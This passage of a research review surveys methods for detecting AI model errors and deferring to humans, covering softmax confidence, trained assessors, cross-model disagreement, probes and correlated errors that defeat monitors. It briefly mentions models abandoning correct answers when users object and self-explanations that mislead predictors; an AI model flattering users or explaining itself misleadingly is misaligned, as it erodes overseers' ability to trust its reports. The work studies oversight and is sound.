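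It also shows why r(x) depends on the model. The best possible classifier would err only on inputs whose correct label is itself uncertain, so its r(x) would be a fact about the world. Every real classifier makes further errors, so r(x) changes when engineers replace the classifier.

In a toy example, Franc and colleagues centred three classes at −1, 1 and 3 on a line and put the novel inputs in a narrow band around 3. They required each method to accept at least 70% of ordinary inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. Of the methods that met this requirement, the best possible novelty detector had the highest error rate on the ordinary inputs it accepted, at 15.7%. It rejected inputs around 3, where the classifier was usually right, rather than those near the class boundaries at about 0 and 2, where classification is hardest. A method that used risk alone accepted too many novel inputs. Combining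 risk and novelty, with a suitable weight, lowered the error rate to 13.3%.

Gains on real images have been smaller. When CIFAR-10 was the ordinary collection and CIFAR-100 the novel one, softmax confidence gave an error rate of 0.68% on accepted ordinary images, a nearest-neighbour novelty score gave 0.67%, and the two together gave 0.65%. Li and colleagues' study of misclassifications and outliers found that the benefit depends on how different the novel images look from the training set. They counted accepted novel images as errors and averaged the error rate over all levels of coverage. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding the best novelty score to softmax confidence reduced this average from 36.8% to 31.3% when the novel images looked very different, but only from 20.2% to 19.6% when they looked similar. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test results to pick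 the best thresholds.

### Novelty scores compared with softmax confidence

The theory requires an estimate of risk, and the simplest is softmax confidence. This measure is old and crude, and much of the work on novelty detection was meant to improve on it. But by 2022, researchers had begun to notice that the newer scores were often worse than softmax confidence at finding a model's mistakes.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from four research fields that were all meant to detect failures but had rarely been tested against each other. Their tests included new classes, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and 15 kinds of image damage at five intensities. Plain softmax confidence was the best method overall. Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the confusion over evaluation to the labels that novelty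 researchers use. An "outlier" label doesn't depend on the classifier's prediction, so the standard tests reward a detector for accepting an ordinary image even if the classifier gets it wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues also warn that AUROC can be a misleading measure of error detection. Some methods retrain the classifier, which changes the set of errors they then have to detect. A method that makes the classifier worse can achieve a higher AUROC if the added errors are easy to spot. They therefore recommend a measure that counts the errors remaining among accepted inputs at every level of coverage, so that a method isn't rewarded for detecting errors it caused.

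Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, showed how much the outlier label can distort a comparison. They set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images and measured how many novel ones it also accepted. With every ordinary image included, softmax confidence did 27.54% worse than a newer method called GradNorm. When they kept only the ordinary images the classifier labelled correctly, softmax confidence did 16.55% better. It did worse in the first comparison largely because it gave low scores to images the classifier got wrong, which is what an error detector should do.

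Across 45 classifiers, Zhu and colleagues found that softmax confidence matched or beat the more recent detectors. Some of those detectors almost failed with one classifier and came first with another, which makes it hard to choose a good detector without considering the model.

The pattern has held up in newer systems, though not on every dataset. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested networks that recognise human actions from video and a record of the motion between frames. On one large dataset, softmax confidence separated errors from correct outputs with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the energy score. On a set of kitchen videos, both scored about 0.77.

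Liu and colleagues also discuss why a popular way to improve novelty detection can make a network's mistakes harder to detect. Engineers train the network to give low confidence to a collection of outliers. This narrows the range of confidence it gives to ordinary inputs, which makes its right and wrong answers on them harder to tell apart.

### What softmax confidence misses

Softmax confidence is still only one number, and it discards most of what the network computed. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) try to identify which of the discarded information would help find errors.

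One of their networks represents each image with 768 features. Around any given image, a small change to these features alters the confidence most along one direction in the feature space, and practically not at all along the 767 directions at right angles to it. Two images can therefore have the same confidence but very different features, and that difference might show that one of the labels is wrong.

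Most of the extra information is redundant, because distances in the full feature space largely reflect how well an image fits one class and not the others, which the confidence already captures. Shin and Kim found that comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, raised the AUROC of a feature-based score by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence. Variation outside the network's main directions remained useful. Their method, CANARY, measures this variation in four steps.

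1. Take the features of all training images that the network labels correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Subtract the average and remove these directions from a new image's features. For a network with 768 features, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
2. Compare that residual with those of correctly labelled training images in the class that the network has predicted, and record the distance to the 100th nearest. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
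3. Convert the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles among correctly labelled validation images. Call the results s_r and s_m, with low values suspicious in both cases.
4. Combine them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, and defer on the lowest values of S. Engineers choose the weight w with ordinary validation images.

Suppose that w = 0.8 and that an image has higher confidence than 90% of correct validation images, but only 1% of those images lie further from their class. Then S = 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.01, or about −1.0. An image at the median on both measures scores ln 0.5, or about −0.7. CANARY therefore ranks the confident image as more suspect, whereas softmax confidence alone would rank it as safer.

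CANARY resembles a novelty check, but it measures novelty relative to the model's own answer. An ordinary photograph of a frog, for example, may look unusual for a ship if the model labels it one. Plaut and colleagues' agent likewise asks for help if the mentor never took the proposed action in a similar situation.

Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 sets of shifted images, for a total of 385 comparisons. Seventy-five sets contained damaged images, each with a different kind or degree of damage. Another contained natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, and the last contained drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 comparisons on their main measure, which is based on the error rate among accepted images, and in 379 on AUROC. The average AUROC for three of the networks was as follows.

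| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

The gains are less than one percentage point for all three networks, which sounds less impressive than the count of 382. Softmax confidence usually gets most of the weight, up to 95%, so CANARY can rarely do much better or much worse than softmax confidence. The gains were largest for networks whose confidence was a poor guide on its own.

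The novelty scores did badly, and with the first network the Mahalanobis score was worse than guessing. This test puts them at a disadvantage because each of the 77 sets contains only shifted images. A score that detects the shift gives all of these images a similar value, which doesn't separate the errors from the correct outputs. A novelty score would be more useful in a mixed stream of ordinary and damaged images. The results also don't directly concern ordinary images, although the researchers used them to set the weight.

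Shin and Kim say that CANARY cannot find errors on images that are typical of the wrong class in both their main features and the residual, because the network is confident and the distance is small. A spurious feature could well produce this kind of error.

### Language models that predict their own correctness

A classifier's confidence is a by-product of choosing a label, but researchers can ask a language model directly whether an answer is correct, or train it to predict correctness. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large test of both approaches, on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

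In the first, the model answers a question and then estimates the probability, called P(True), that its answer is true. The largest model could separate its right answers from its wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming, although models tended to overestimate the probability that their own answers were true. It did better when the researchers first showed it several other answers it had produced to the same question.

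In the second, the researchers trained the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before it proposed one. They sampled many answers to each training question and used the share of correct ones as the target, so six right out of ten gave a target of 0.6. A model trained this way on trivia could also predict, to some extent, which questions it would get right in mathematics, programming and story completion, but its probabilities were often badly off on these new tasks. The estimates rose when the prompt included a document with relevant information, or a useful hint for a mathematical problem. A check only for unfamiliar questions would miss that difference, because the question is the same with or without the document.

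Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) concerns the world, because whether an answer is correct does not depend on who proposed it. P(IK) is supposed to concern the model, but they acknowledge that a model might learn to estimate how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer it. To test this, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, and training on its own record of successes helped slightly more than training on the other's.

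This result gives the argument from the two hospitals limited support. The models had some information about their own particular errors, but the differences were modest. This suggests that much of what they had learned was general difficulty, and one estimate of that could serve several models. The models are also several generations old, so the balance between model-specific and general information may have shifted since.

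### Metacognition as a design principle

Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that metacognition should be a general design principle for AI. Following psychologists, they divide it into monitoring, which assesses how a task is going, and control, which uses that assessment to decide what to do next. For each input, their controller chooses the method that minimises the sum of the expected loss, the cost of the method and the cost of running the controller.

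Deferral fits this scheme if we treat a person as an accurate but expensive method. Suppose each error costs $100, a person's time costs $10 per case, and the person is always right. On 1,000 cases, a model with a 5% error rate makes 50 errors, which cost $5,000, while sending every case to the person costs $10,000. A controller that refers 100 cases, including 40 of the 50 errors, reduces the total to $2,000, made up of $1,000 for the person's time and $1,000 for the remaining errors. The controller is worth using if it costs less to run than the $3,000 it saves over the model alone.

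Chuprov and colleagues consider the objection that larger models will make such controllers unnecessary. They reply that attention to uncertainty should make systems more robust at any scale, and that computing costs matter anyway. Their case study does little to settle the question for deferral. In it, 20 computers jointly train a medical-image classifier, four of them send updates based on false labels, and a server tries to exclude the bad updates. This is a form of monitoring, but the server judges updates during training and does not predict whether the finished classifier is right about a particular scan.

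They also admit that a model that signals errors can make errors itself, as human metacognition does. They note that even accurate error detection can make a classifier worse overall if the system replaces the rejected labels with bad guesses. This problem is less serious if the system hands the case to a competent person instead.

### The objection that confidence is unreliable

Critics of this approach can agree that errors are the right target and still doubt that a model's own signals will find them, and there is plenty of evidence for that doubt. On the hard natural photographs in Shin and Kim's tests, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 with one network and 0.55, close to chance, with another. In the car-wash puzzle, several models put overwhelming probability on the wrong answer.

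Part of the objection confuses two kinds of reliability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Deferral with a threshold only requires that errors tend to get lower confidence than correct outputs. A model that is 99% confident when it is right and 95% confident when it is wrong is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would catch every error. Calibration can also often be repaired afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with human feedback looked badly calibrated, and that a single adjustment to how concentrated their probabilities were mostly fixed this. Such an adjustment makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it can't fix a model that is more confident in a wrong answer than in most of its right ones.

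Another reply is that a model contains more evidence than its final confidence. The action-recognition networks of Liu and colleagues can make predictions from the video alone, from the motion alone, and from both together. When the combined prediction was less confident than one of the separate ones, the network was more often wrong, probably because the two sources conflicted. Such conflict can be a useful warning even when the combined confidence is still fairly high.

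In tests by Kadavath and colleagues, language models' ability to check answers improved faster with scale than their ability to produce them. If that continues, stronger models should catch a larger share of their own mistakes. But the errors they still make may be the ones their checks are least able to find.

Which inputs a monitor misjudges therefore matters more than how many. Suppose a model errs on 5% of inputs and its monitor misjudges 10%. The monitor misses only one in ten of the model's errors if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, but it can miss all of them if both are wrong on the same inputs. Sharing the model's features and training is an obvious way for a monitor to end up wrong on the same inputs, which is the main reason to look for a monitor outside the model.

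## The case for an assessor outside the model

A model that always gives the same output for the same input gets a fixed set of inputs wrong, namely all those outside its scope.

For a given model, the input alone determines whether the model makes a confident error. A check that reads only the input could therefore flag every such error and nothing else, without seeing the model's output, confidence or internal states. The check needs information about the model, but engineers can build that in beforehand from a record of the model's failures.

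A novelty check accepts a photograph of a frog that a network has mislabelled as a ship, but a check that used a list of the network's known mistakes would reject it. This second check is specific to the network, but the network isn't assessing itself. Whether a system that uses such a check avoids higher-order monitoring is a separate question.

The argument shows that a perfect check exists, but not that anyone can build one. A list of recorded failures covers only inputs someone has already tested, so a useful check has to generalise from those failures to new inputs.

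The argument does limit what self-assessment could add. A deterministic model's internal states follow from its input and weights, so they contain no information about an error beyond what those already determine. Their advantage would be making that information easier to get. If a model fails to recall someone's birthday, its internal states might show this plainly, while an outsider would need a record of which birthdays the model gets right. The dispute is about how much of a model's pattern of errors an outsider can learn from a record of reasonable size.

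### Assessors trained on past results

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and two co-authors introduced checks of this kind in 2022 and called them assessors. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes how to train one. Engineers run the model on questions with known answers and mark each output right or wrong. They convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the mark from the embedding. The classifier can then estimate the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly before the model runs.

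That probability can't always be close to 0 or 1, because language models choose their words partly at random. If a model gets a question right in 70% of attempts, a check based only on the question can do no better than estimate 70%. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo reduced this randomness as far as the settings allowed, but some remained.

A good assessor can make a weaker model the safer choice. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other is better on average, but its failures follow no pattern. The first is safer because a person can take over at night. Assessors in the benchmark can't read the model's answers, partly so that a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead them.

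Their first results were poor. They paired each of 41 language models with each of 12 simple assessors and tested the 492 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Most assessors performed close to chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. When the system could be wrong on up to 20% of the questions it accepted, the best pairs did reasonably well, which is unsurprising because the best model was right 75% of the time without an assessor. With a limit of 10%, the share of questions they could accept dropped sharply, and with limits below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. The results were even worse on a different set of questions.

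These were baselines, and a question's embedding may reflect its topic more than whether a model can work out the answer. Still, the first systematic attempts to build a check fell far short of the perfect one that is possible according to the error-set argument.

### Training on several models' records

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) notes that assessors generalise better when they learn from the results of more models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) extend this idea considerably in *Generalized Correctness Models*.

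Researchers first tested whether a model has an advantage at predicting its own correctness. They trained two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, probably because it was better at the exam.

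If a model has no special advantage at predicting whether its own answers are correct, there is no reason to train a predictor on only one model's record. Xiao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. Each example contained a question, the name of the model that answered it, the answer, and whether it was correct. They compared this general predictor with specific predictors, each trained on one model's record. The predictors had the following AUROCs on MMLU:

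| Model to predict | Specific predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

In the third row, the specific predictor, Qwen3-8B trained to predict itself, did worse than the same model trained on eight models' records. The last two rows are more striking because the general predictor matched or beat predictors trained on those models without having seen any of their results. It also did far better than Llama3-70B's own estimate of whether its answer was true, with an AUROC of 0.849 versus 0.584. With the error rate among accepted answers limited to 5%, the general predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own confidence and 10.8% more than a specific predictor.

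Little of the predictor's performance seems to depend on information about particular models. When Xiao and colleagues removed the models' names from a version that was given only the question and the chosen option, the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Including the chosen option, however, raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. The predictor therefore works partly by comparing the answer with what it has itself learned about the subject, which works well unless it has learned the same error as the model it is assessing.

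### Disagreement between models

A second opinion doesn't require any training. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, put the same question to several models and measure how much their answers differ in meaning. Let S_self be the average similarity between repeated answers from the model under test, and S_cross the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. They define three scores:

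- internal inconsistency, 1 − S_self
- total uncertainty, 1 − S_cross
- the difference between them, S_self − S_cross, which measures how much more the model agrees with itself than with the others.

A model that gives almost the same wrong answer every time might have S_self = 0.95. Its internal inconsistency is then only 0.05, so asking it again is unlikely to reveal the error. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.40 to those of other models, total uncertainty is 0.60, and nearly all of it comes from disagreement between the models.

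The main tests used five models with seven to nine billion parameters, from different developers, on ten tasks that included trivia, translation, mathematics and summarising. Hamidieh and colleagues calculated each measure from ten answers, two from each of the five models for total uncertainty and all ten from one model for internal inconsistency. Total uncertainty had the higher average AUROC on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and 0.13 on translation from German, but it was small on school mathematics. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest internal inconsistency, the models disagreed significantly more about wrong answers, the confident errors that repeated sampling misses, than about right ones. Other researchers have applied a similar idea, using a probe on a second model's internal states to catch errors the first model repeats.

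Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method works less well when models have different strengths. If each model succeeds on different questions, a correct answer often meets disagreement from models that are wrong. The method works best when models tend to be right together and wrong in different ways, and it fails if they are wrong in the same way. It also needs questions with essentially one correct answer, because two good summaries of the same article, for example, can differ a great deal.

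### Private information about errors

The strongest reason to prefer self-assessment would be that a model's internal states contain usable information about its errors that no outsider has. The comparison of Llama and Qwen suggests otherwise, but Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that agreement between models was hiding this information. They treat a model's internal state on a question as a combination of two parts:

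h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private.

The public part reflects features of the question that any model could pick up, such as its topic, while the private part reflects what happens only in this model, such as whether it has retrieved a fact.

To separate the two, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal states, to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe read the target's own states. An external probe read another model's states as that model processed the same question. The external probe counts as an outside assessor because it had no access to the target's states, although it had much more information than the wording of the question. The targets were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

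On the full datasets, self-probes had no consistent advantage over external probes. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Llama mostly succeeds where Gemma does, signs of success in Llama's states also predict Gemma's success, so an external probe can do well without any information specific to Gemma.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Self-probes now did better than external probes for all three models on all three factual datasets, by about 5%. In mathematics they still had no advantage, and external probes were sometimes better.

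The 5% is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the self-probe closed:

(self-probe AUROC − external AUROC) / (1 − external AUROC).

In a version of the test that added a larger model as a source of external probes, the advantage for Gemma on TriviaQA was 0.034 in AUROC, or 6.8% of the distance. Together these figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the external probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. So on the questions where private information should matter most, the self-probe was only slightly better than guessing. (These are averages over the network's layers. At the best layer, the advantage reached 0.08.)

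The choice of questions also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's states show that Llama will succeed, the probe will tend to predict that Gemma will succeed too, which is always wrong on these questions. The result is good evidence that private information exists, but it probably overstates how much a self-probe would add in ordinary use, where the models mostly agree.

The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because which obscure facts a model can recall depends on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem can largely be judged from the problem itself. On the factual tasks, the self-probe's advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which Ashuach and colleagues take as a sign of memory retrieval. On this evidence, an outside assessor does as well or nearly as well as a self-probe in mathematics and slightly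 worse on facts, at least for models of this size.

### Explaining one answer and predicting many

Two other studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether models have special access to themselves. Both measure what a model does rather than whether it is right, so they are only indirectly relevant to deferral.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that models do have an advantage. They gave a model a case, such as a patient's description, and asked it for a diagnosis and an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. An increase in accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, would mean the explanation had removed a third of the prediction errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of these errors.

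They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, self-explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and the substitutes removed 31.7%, almost nine-tenths as many. Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations were also so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong.

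Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found no such advantage. They measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways under different conditions. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many school subjects. When a model could see its own past record, its predictions of its other rates had an average correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, achieved 0.28. Averaging the other models' rates gave a better prediction, with a correlation of 0.53.

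On the evaluation closest to error prediction, which measured how models' performance varied between subjects, that average reached 0.83. A model that had seen the exact questions reached only 0.43 when predicting its own results. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation there was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could add very little.

The two results are compatible if models have some access to how they produced a particular answer but little to their general habits. Blandfort and Pawar suggest something similar. A single run of the network contains the process that produces one answer, but not a rate over hundreds of situations. Deferral concerns one input at a time, so the first study is more relevant in this respect. But information about how a model reached an answer is different from information about whether the answer is right.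 A model could accurately explain that it recommended walking to the car wash because it was only 50 metres away, and the recommendation would still be wrong because the car has to be there to be washed.

### Labels, updates and cost

Trained assessors need examples of failure, and good models don't produce many. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, engineers have to check about a million outputs to collect 1,000 errors. Deferral provides some labels, because a person resolves each deferred case and engineers can compare that answer with the model's. But these labels cover only cases that already looked suspicious. Confident errors that the system acted on will be missing from the training data unless someone checks a sample of accepted cases.

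The record also goes out of date when the model changes, and developers often replace their models every few months. To address this, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo train one assessor on results from many earlier models, then test the new model on about 100 reference questions. The assessor uses the pattern of right and wrong answers as a description of the new model and combines it with the features of each new question.

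They tried this on versions of GPT-4, using an assessor trained on OpenAI's earlier models. On familiar kinds of questions, it did almost as well as assessors trained on more than 20,000 of the new model's own results. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked as well as more elaborate methods. On kinds of questions missing from the training data, such as arithmetic, all the assessors did worse and some were of little use. Xiao and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Their general predictor ranked answers well on a new set of trivia questions, but its probabilities were badly off until they adjusted it with 5% of the new data.

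An outside assessor may handle an update to the model more easily than a change in the questions. Model updates also cause problems for self-assessment. A probe trained on one version's internal states needs retraining for the next. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the earlier model.

The added computation is a weaker objection. An assessor that reads only the question can save money, because the system doesn't have to run an expensive model on questions that model will probably get wrong. The general predictor takes about an eighth of a second per answer. The time also depends on the features an assessor uses. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), an assessor that used embeddings took about 40 times as long as one that used ratings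 of what each question demands. Comparing several models takes more computation because they all have to run, although Hamidieh and colleagues improved on self-consistency even with only one additional model, less than half the size of the first.

### Errors that models share

The most serious objection is that an assessor outside the model may still make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 missed the same 160 questions, each of which had ten options. On one question they all chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of them did. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. It also found that more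 accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much this matters when two models judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

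p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 4% of false claims get past both, so the second model catches four-fifths of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%, and the second model catches only about half of the first one's errors.

Choosing an assessor from a different developer can make the two models' errors less correlated. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests. In the example above, that would reduce the share of false claims that both models accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using an assessor that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce that share to 6.3%. In the actual tests, pairing models from different families made little difference, and with one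 method the pairs did slightly worse. Reading internal states instead of answers helped only because it was more accurate; the errors were just as correlated. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

Engineers can detect some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", both must be wrong about one of them. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as those of two correct models, so this check misses the error. A detector that Gorbett and colleagues trained on labelled examples of shared errors reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar material, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

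Errors that models share are a bigger problem for checks based on disagreement between models than for assessors trained on failures. Most models failed the car-wash test, so a panel of other models would probably also have recommended walking. A trained assessor doesn't depend on any model being right, because people supplied the correct answers in its training data. With enough examples like the questions Wu and colleagues wrote, it might learn to flag others of that kind, even if every model gets them wrong. However, it would have to recognise new questions from examples that may look quite different, and assessors have so far been weakest on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

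## The case that self-assessment repeats the model's errors

A trained assessor learns from correct answers that people supplied, but a model checking its own answer usually has no such help. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and probably approve it on a second look, because both responses draw on the same mistaken association.

Sceptics about self-assessment think that most confident errors come from misconceptions, which a model tends to repeat when it checks its own work. They can agree that a second look catches slips, such as a dropped minus sign. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 70 of them slips and 30 misconceptions, and its self-check catches 60 of the slips but only three of the misconceptions. The check removes 63% of the errors, but 27 of the 37 that remain are misconceptions. If later training gets rid of most of the slips,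 the same check will catch few of the model's errors.

### Confidence in popular wrong answers

People have a similar problem. The psychologist Asher Koriat gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were of each choice. He reported in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008) that people tended to be more confident when they chose the popular answer, whether or not it was correct. Confidence was a good guide to accuracy on questions that most people got right, but on questions that most people got wrong, those who chose the wrong answer tended to be more confident than the few who chose the right one.

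In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat proposes that a person answers a question by drawing a few considerations from memory and going with the majority, and feels confident to the extent that the considerations agree. Suppose that 70% of what people remember about Australian cities favours Sydney over Canberra as the capital, and that someone draws five considerations independently. All five will favour Sydney about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and Canberra about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). When all five agree, they are about 69 times as likely to favour the wrong answer as the right one.

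A second person doesn't necessarily help. In another 2012 paper, *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat paired people who had answered separately and took the answer of the more confident partner. This worked well on most questions, but on those that most people got wrong, the less confident partner was the better choice.

Checking whether a language model's repeated answers agree is much like the process Koriat describes. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples will only make that answer look more certain.

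### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They first record the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. They then sample 15 more answers with moderate randomness and use another model to test whether all 16 mean the same thing. A wrong answer is a self-consistent error if they do, and an inconsistent error if even one differs.

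They counted both kinds of error on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Tan and colleagues tested how well existing methods detect self-consistent errors by building one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with the same number of inconsistent ones. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, were as follows.

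| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Model's estimate that its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Same probe plus a second model's states | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Its score of 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. These errors show practically no variation, while some correct answers do vary, so the method tends to rank the errors as safer than correct answers. The results for the other methods are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that a probe will do worse on these errors.

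The probe's score of 0.79 was still much better than guessing, so internal states do give some warning of self-consistent errors, at least in this model, contrary to the strongest sceptical claim. But the warning is weaker than for other errors, and it transfers less well to new subjects. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on trivia and tested it on science, it scored 0.73 on self-consistent errors and 0.91 on the others.

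They got the best results by adding a second model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. (Llama is five times larger and presumably knew many of the answers, so two models of equal ability might overlap more.) They had the second model read the first one's answer, trained a probe on its states, and combined the two probes' scores:

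score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × second model's probe.

They chose the weight λ on separate validation questions. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight was λ = 1, so the smaller model's states contributed nothing to the score. Even a three-billion-parameter Llama by itself reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own states.

### Agreement in commercial models

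Most of this evidence comes from small open models, which leaves open whether stronger models have the same problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who put difficult questions to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and sampled 50 answers to each. The table shows what would have happened on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, if a system had accepted the majority answer only when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

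| Model | Error rate without deferral | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but deferring on almost a quarter of the questions lowered its error rate by only four percentage points. A similar rule cut mini's error rate on the same questions by a quarter, although it also deferred more often. Some of the models' consistency came from a tendency to pick options in certain positions in the list, regardless of their content.

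The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the main comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and mini on 63%, but both models' majority answers were right 48% of the time.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length before answering. In a smaller, exploratory check of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Ding found similar overconfidence in the most capable of the three. Ding also found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least in the two smaller sizes.

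Reasoning models make far fewer mistakes, but resampling may not remove the ones that remain. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got about 98% or 99% right, making between 12 and 22 errors. Sampling five answers to each question and taking a majority vote did not meaningfully change accuracy, which suggests that many of the errors recurred.

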